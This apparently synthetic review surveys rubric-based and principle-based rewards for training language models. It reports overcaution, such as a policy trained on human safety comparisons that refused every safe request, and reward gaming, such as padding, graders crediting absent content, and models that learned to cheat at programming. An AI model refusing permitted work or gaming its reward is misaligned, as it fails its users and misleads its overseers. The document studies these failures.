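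Changing the criteria's weights does not help. If the doctor's visit were worth 50 points, the advantages would be the same, because every answer would still miss those points. They would also be the same if the antihistamine were worth 0.2 points instead of 2. GRPO thus gives the full push to whichever criterion separates the sampled answers, even if the rubric's author considered it minor.

*RuACT* (2026) calls a criterion inactive when it gives no signal because every answer to a prompt meets it or none does. During medical training of Qwen3-4B with eight answers per prompt, the criterion was unreachable (no answer met it) in 25.2% of about 123,000 checks and saturated (every answer met it) in 35.7%, so 60.9% of the checks gave no signal.

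Many unreachable criteria are within the model's ability. In a sample of 100 such criteria, the model met the criterion in 1.1% of ordinary answers and in 91.3% of answers when the prompt stated it. At 1.1%, a group of eight answers has only about a 9% chance of containing a success. Even with 64 answers instead of eight, the model met only 21% of the unreachable criteria at least once.

Saturated criteria have a different problem. Every answer passes them, even though the answers may differ in quality. A separate judge found such differences for 71% of saturated criteria. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that over-optimisation arises largely because rewards fail to separate excellent answers from merely great ones. They refine rubrics by contrasting high-quality answers.

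When criteria are unreachable, *RuACT* adds up to three of them to the prompt and samples a guided answer. If this answer scores higher than all eight ordinary ones, the method trains the policy to match, without the criteria in its prompt, the next-token probabilities it gives with them. When a criterion is saturated, another model proposes narrower ones. The method keeps up to three that distinguish between the current answers and gives them half of the original weight. In the cough example, a narrower criterion might be whether the answer explains how mucus from the nose irritates the throat.

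After 200 training steps, the full method met 42.9% of a set of initially unreachable criteria at least once in eight answers, compared with 35.0% for ordinary GRPO. On four medical and scientific benchmarks, it averaged 59.1%, compared with 56.5% for GRPO and 57.3% for a method that reweights criteria.

The narrower criteria improved the reward only a little, raising how often its ranking of answers agreed with a separate judge from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling these criteria made the rewards separate even more pairs of answers, but agreement fell to 53.6%. Separating answers is therefore useful only if the reward separates them by quality. Narrower criteria only subdivide what the rubric already covers, so they cannot add a missing trait.

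### General criteria against padding

The simplest way to cover faults is to add the same few criteria to every rubric. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) added general criteria against excessive and off-topic content after training on checklists had produced long-winded introductions. One version of its method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on an instruction-following test from 71.4 to 73.6, while DPO with ArmoRM's scores lowered it to 70.4. These scores do not show how much the general criteria contributed.

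Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested such criteria separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used and added two criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. They also tried giving absence criteria more weight and using OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria at each training step by comparing the policy's answers with those of a control model. GPT-5.4 then compared the resulting answers with the original model's, without a rubric.

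| Reward in training | Rubric criteria met | Sentences both necessary and correct | Preferred to the original model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric and two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
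| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The first three repairs barely helped, possibly because the general criteria were often inactive. A long answer from a small model will rarely contain only necessary sentences, so all 16 sampled answers may fail that criterion. It then cannot distinguish between them, however much weight it has. Ryu and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

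### Charging for every unnecessary sentence

Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, produced the last row of the table. FORK borrows two measures from information retrieval, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the rubric, by weight, that the answer covers. Precision is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader first identifies the sentences that contribute to each criterion. Every criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the answer. The grader checks separately whether each sentence is correct. In its simplest form, the reward is

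reward = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer covers 60% of the rubric in 20 sentences, of which only 5 are both necessary and correct. Its precision is 25% and its reward is 0.35. If the model drops ten unnecessary sentences, precision doubles to 50% and the reward rises to 0.55, while a reward for coverage alone would stay at 0.60. FORK's reward depends on the amount of padding, so it gives a signal even when every sampled answer contains some.

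Training with FORK kept most of the gain in rubric coverage that came from training on the rubric alone, and the answers were much shorter. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the formula with a simple average of precision and recall, coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, because high precision could then make up for covering less of the rubric.

The policy in the "overall preference" row did almost as well on the comparisons. Its grader decided whether it preferred the policy's answer to the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. FORK's more elaborate scoring therefore only slightly increases how often the judge prefers the answers, though it covers more of the rubric.

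### Revising the rubric during training

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether graders give credit for content that an answer does not contain. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and removed the content that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they instead removed generic statements and left the required content in place, the two graders still gave 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively.

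The method has the grader score each criterion three times, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and then uses the lowest score. A further score for how well the evidence supports the whole answer caps the reward. The method can then cut the reward by up to half if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. This penalty works as a general criterion against padding, but it is graded rather than pass or fail.

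Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria. Under the criterion "considers the patient's location", for example, a grader may credit a remark that guidelines vary by region. The revised version would require the answer to ask where the patient lives. Each revision must improve agreement with reference judgements on held-out answers, without changing what the criterion requires. By the end, the method had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria it trained on and 30% of those for PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research.

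Qwen3-4B scored 78.4% on PubMedQA with this method and 72.4% with ordinary GRPO. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions, the scores were 13.0 and 10.6. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 76.6% and 13.3 on the same tests with a fixed rubric, so much of the gain may be possible without revising the rubric. Each result comes from a single training run.

Retraining the original model from the start with the final rubric raised its HealthBench score only from 8.8 to 9.0. Fan and Yoon take this to mean that the order of the revisions matters, because each one addresses the mistakes the policy is making at the time. If they are right, a developer cannot simply reuse a revised rubric for another model.

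*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but hides some of them at random during training, so that no single criterion influences too many updates. Its stated advantage is avoiding the extra work of writing criteria against faults. But the reward still doesn't cover any fault that the full rubric omits.

### Tests on traits outside the rubric

A repair that raises rubric scores may still make other traits worse, as the length penalty did through bias substitution. Of these methods, FORK was tested most directly for this, because GPT-5.4 also rated its answers without a rubric.

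| Quality, judged without a rubric | Original model | Rubric alone | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

FORK undid most of the damage from training on the rubric alone, although its answers remained less concise than the original model's. Correctness and conciseness are close to what FORK's reward measures, so they are not independent tests. Safety is a better test because the precision part of the reward doesn't cover it, though the rubrics do include safety disclaimers.

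Changing the judge's instructions raised the share of medical comparisons that FORK won from 68.0% to 84.8%. FORK was ahead with both sets of instructions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

*RuACT*'s four main benchmarks all use rubrics, but it also tested the medically trained models on general questions and instructions. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 8.31 to 8.64 on the first turn of MT-Bench conversations and from 58.5% to 59.9% on FollowBench, an instruction-following test. On these tests, *RuACT* compares the trained model only with the original, so ordinary GRPO might have done as well. Neither score measures factual correctness or padding separately.

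*MetaRubric* uses PubMedQA to check its results against fixed answers instead of a grader's opinion. But the training rubric had a criterion for getting that same answer right, so the test measures something the rubric covers. None of these three studies included confidence or flattery in its main tests, though both are among the traits that Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking after any correction to a reward.

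## Written principles as the source of the reward

A rubric covers one prompt or one field, and nobody can write rubrics for everything users might ask. Some developers instead write a single document about how a model should behave and derive the training signal from it. The document can mention flattery, confidence and tone, but it affects training only through what a grader scores or what the training examples contain.

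### Comparisons judged by a principle

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements about harm with a language model's. They worked at Anthropic, whose earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial topics because the people comparing its answers had rewarded evasion. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

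In the first of two training stages, an assistant trained only to be helpful responds to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then pick a principle at random and tell the assistant to criticise its answer against that principle and rewrite it. They do this four times for each answer, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle, then picks the better answer as if answering a multiple-choice question. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mix and used its scores for reinforcement learning. The principles therefore affect the policy through a reward model that gives a single score and, like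 any other reward model, can extrapolate from the comparisons it was trained on.

When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up almost certain. Policies trained on these judgements gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the recorded probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference is a lead of 4.6 points and a 60% preference is a lead of 0.41. At β = 0.5, the first lead multiplies an answer's odds by almost 10,000 and the second by 2.25.

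In conversations with crowdworkers, the resulting 52-billion-parameter model was almost never evasive, and it was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, but the people who supplied the older models' training data had no such instruction.

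With too much training, the model became harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Such reassurance can seem polite and friendly in a single reply, and a judge that sees one pair of answers at a time can't detect the repetition, just as it can't detect a lack of variety. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

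### Small statements about a refusal

When the principles are general, what counts as harmful depends on the judging model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted closer control over how OpenAI's models refuse requests. Their rules sort requests by topic and assign each kind one of three responses: comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy when a user talks about self-harm.

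They broke each response down into statements that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The method also combines these probabilities into broader grades, such as "ideal", and adds everything to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = R(x,y) + w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + …

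Each φ is one of the probabilities and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimise the following loss over pairs of answers:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

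The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a forbidden answer 2 points above a refusal. The rules must then score the refusal 3 points higher to give it a lead of 1. At β = 0.5, a policy that refused such requests half the time would then refuse 88% of the time. But the weights guarantee this lead only on the generated answers, and a policy in training may produce forbidden answers that the helpfulness model scores even higher.

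Fitting about 20 weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. As baselines, the researchers trained one policy on helpfulness alone and another that also used safety comparisons from experienced annotators. Members of the team then evaluated the answers without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Reward in training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
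|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns with the formula FORK uses for precision and recall, so it gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake. A developer who worries more about forbidden content might still choose the human comparisons. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found no forbidden content in 99.8% of answers from the policy trained on human comparisons, compared with 96.0% for the rules and 69.3% for helpfulness alone. All three scored similarly on general tests of ability.

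In Mu and colleagues' first attempt with human comparisons, the policy refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal that annotators had marked down, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up 1% of its data. Adding more examples of bad refusals fixed the problem. The rules avoid it because the grader checks every answer the policy writes during training and can penalise a needless refusal directly.

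The method depends on the grader. Among the graders Mu and colleagues tried, the smallest was 44% accurate on the labelled answers and the largest was 94% accurate. Policies trained with small graders refused too many safe requests. The rules suit statements that are easy to check. Mu and colleagues expect rules for something like a good essay to be harder to write, and suggest leaving such qualities to human comparisons.

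### A character from a written description

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (*Open Character Training*, 2025) trained whole personalities from short descriptions, without a separate reward model. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and deliberately malicious ones. The humorous persona's statements include "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

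A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the statements. DPO then uses the teacher's answers as the preferred ones. This teaches the persona, but it can also teach any other difference between the two models' answers, including the teacher's writing habits.

Next, the model writes 10,000 texts about its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on all of these to fill in details of the character that the ten statements leave out. This also made the character more stable. In conversations where the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model wrote the second, a classifier recognised the persona more reliably in models that had completed both stages (F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.95) than in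 models trained only with DPO (0.66 to 0.84).

To see how far the effects reached, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had chosen. A judge model guessed the trait from the answer. After 25,000 such answers, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often the model preferred them. Training on the loving persona raised the average correlation between the rankings of three different models from 0.44 to 0.87.

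Traits opposed to the persona, such as arrogance, became less common even though the statements describe only desired behaviour. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the description. Some traits had to become less common because each choice was between two traits, but the opposing traits were among those that fell furthest, which is informative. The same model served as teacher and judge, and the researchers acknowledge that this kind of overlap could bias the results.

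They also report that training hardly affected general abilities, except with the malicious persona. But Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona meant to tell hard truths and to 47.4% with the loving one. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by about 10 points with both. The standard errors were under 1.5 points, so these look like real changes that the training didn't target.

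### What the companies disclose

Anthropic published its current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026 for its general-purpose models. Askell and colleagues write that it plays a "crucial role" in training. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), a post released the same day, that Claude uses the document to write training data. The data include material that helps later models learn the document, conversations where it is relevant, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers.

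The model also seems to learn the text of the document itself during training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in the system prompt. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the description in training.

Anthropic's description of these uses does not include the amount of each kind of data or the weight of the rankings relative to other rewards. It also does not specify whether the rankings train a reward model, as they did in 2022, or are used in a method such as DPO.

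OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation". Staff train and test models against it, but it is mainly for people to read. It deliberately omits training methods because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. OpenAI says that instruction-following, safety and personality often need different techniques. One is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers.

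Outsiders therefore can't tell which sentences in either document were used to make a grader or a training example, and can only test how the models behave.

### Prompts that set principles against each other

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which an answer has to favour one value over the other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions that pushed towards one value or the other. Of the more than 410,000 resulting prompts, the researchers kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently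 different from one another.

Twelve models answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. A grader scored every answer on each value in a pair, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value, took the larger of the two, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six models scored 2 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5.

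At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 prompts, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The four companies have different aims, so these disagreements are weak evidence about any one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at OpenAI's five models, which share one Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied with it, and an answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

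| Prompts sampled (1,000 each) | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column shows how often all five models broke the rules. If they give quite different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer. The share was 0.7% where OpenAI's models disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps find rules that may need revision, but even where it was highest, at least one model usually passed.

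The researchers found several kinds of problem in the flagged cases. Some were conflicts between principles. Under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions and also avoid contributing to harm, so both refusing and answering a risky question can look wrong when it has a plausible research purpose. Other problems came from vague wording. Two models gave opposite but reasonable views on whether a company should charge less in poorer regions, and both broke the rule to keep an objective point of view.

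A gap in the principles can also leave every answer compliant. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others only refused, but the judges passed them all. The principles gave no reason to prefer the more helpful replies, so a reward based only on compliance would not distinguish the two kinds of reply.

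Disagreement between models does not reveal problems that all the models share. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this refusal conflicts with the principle that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion, although it fits the emphasis on factual accuracy.

Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true, and another failed it because of what it omitted. If a developer used such judgements as a reward, the choice of judge would affect which behaviour the policy learned.

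The prompts are also deliberately awkward, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users meet these gaps.

### More rules, or a few broad traits

One response to these gaps is to write clearer rules and test each one. OpenAI argues that explicit rules let the public tell a bug from an intended behaviour and give people who disagree something specific to dispute. It also argues that more capable models would still need such rules, because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs between values are right. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which are meant to cover as many of its statements as possible with a few examples each.

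The refusal experiment is good evidence that this approach works when a grader can check the rules reliably. Rules are also easier to correct than a large set of human comparisons. Mu and colleagues' annotators, for instance, had favoured answers with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A developer can correct a rule by editing a sentence, but may have to collect the comparisons again to fix them.

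Askell and colleagues prefer to cultivate good values and judgement in most cases. They warn that even a narrow rule can broadly affect a model's idea of its own character. If a model always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the user, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. This example is hypothetical, but models that learned to cheat at programming also misbehaved more widely, which supports the general worry.

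The best evidence that good traits spread in the same way comes from Maiya's character training, where ten statements affected many traits they didn't mention. Constitutional AI gives weaker support. Using more principles during the revisions did not improve the revised answers' harmlessness scores, which suggests that a few general principles were enough for that purpose.

Training on broad values has also generalized in unwanted ways, as with the stock reassurance in Constitutional AI. In Bhattacharjee's experiment, grading instructions written for values such as social harmony made a model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Later reinforcement learning may also erode a trained character, as it often did with the preference for America.

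Anthropic and OpenAI both combine firm rules with broader guidance. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reported for Bloomberg that Anthropic's document includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Askell and colleagues consider firm rules most useful where mistakes are very costly or where people might manipulate the model. OpenAI accepts that rules can't capture everything and that increasingly autonomous systems will need broader dispositions, such as expressing uncertainty well. It has also found that some rules become unnecessary. An instruction to show working before answering hard calculations helped its earlier models, but newer ones learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

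They differ on how a model will act when no rule applies. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, which could happen with either approach. None of these studies trained the same model both ways and compared the results on cases that neither text mentions. The prompts from the stress test would suit this comparison, but someone would first have to decide which answers are right, and three capable judges given the same document often disagreed.
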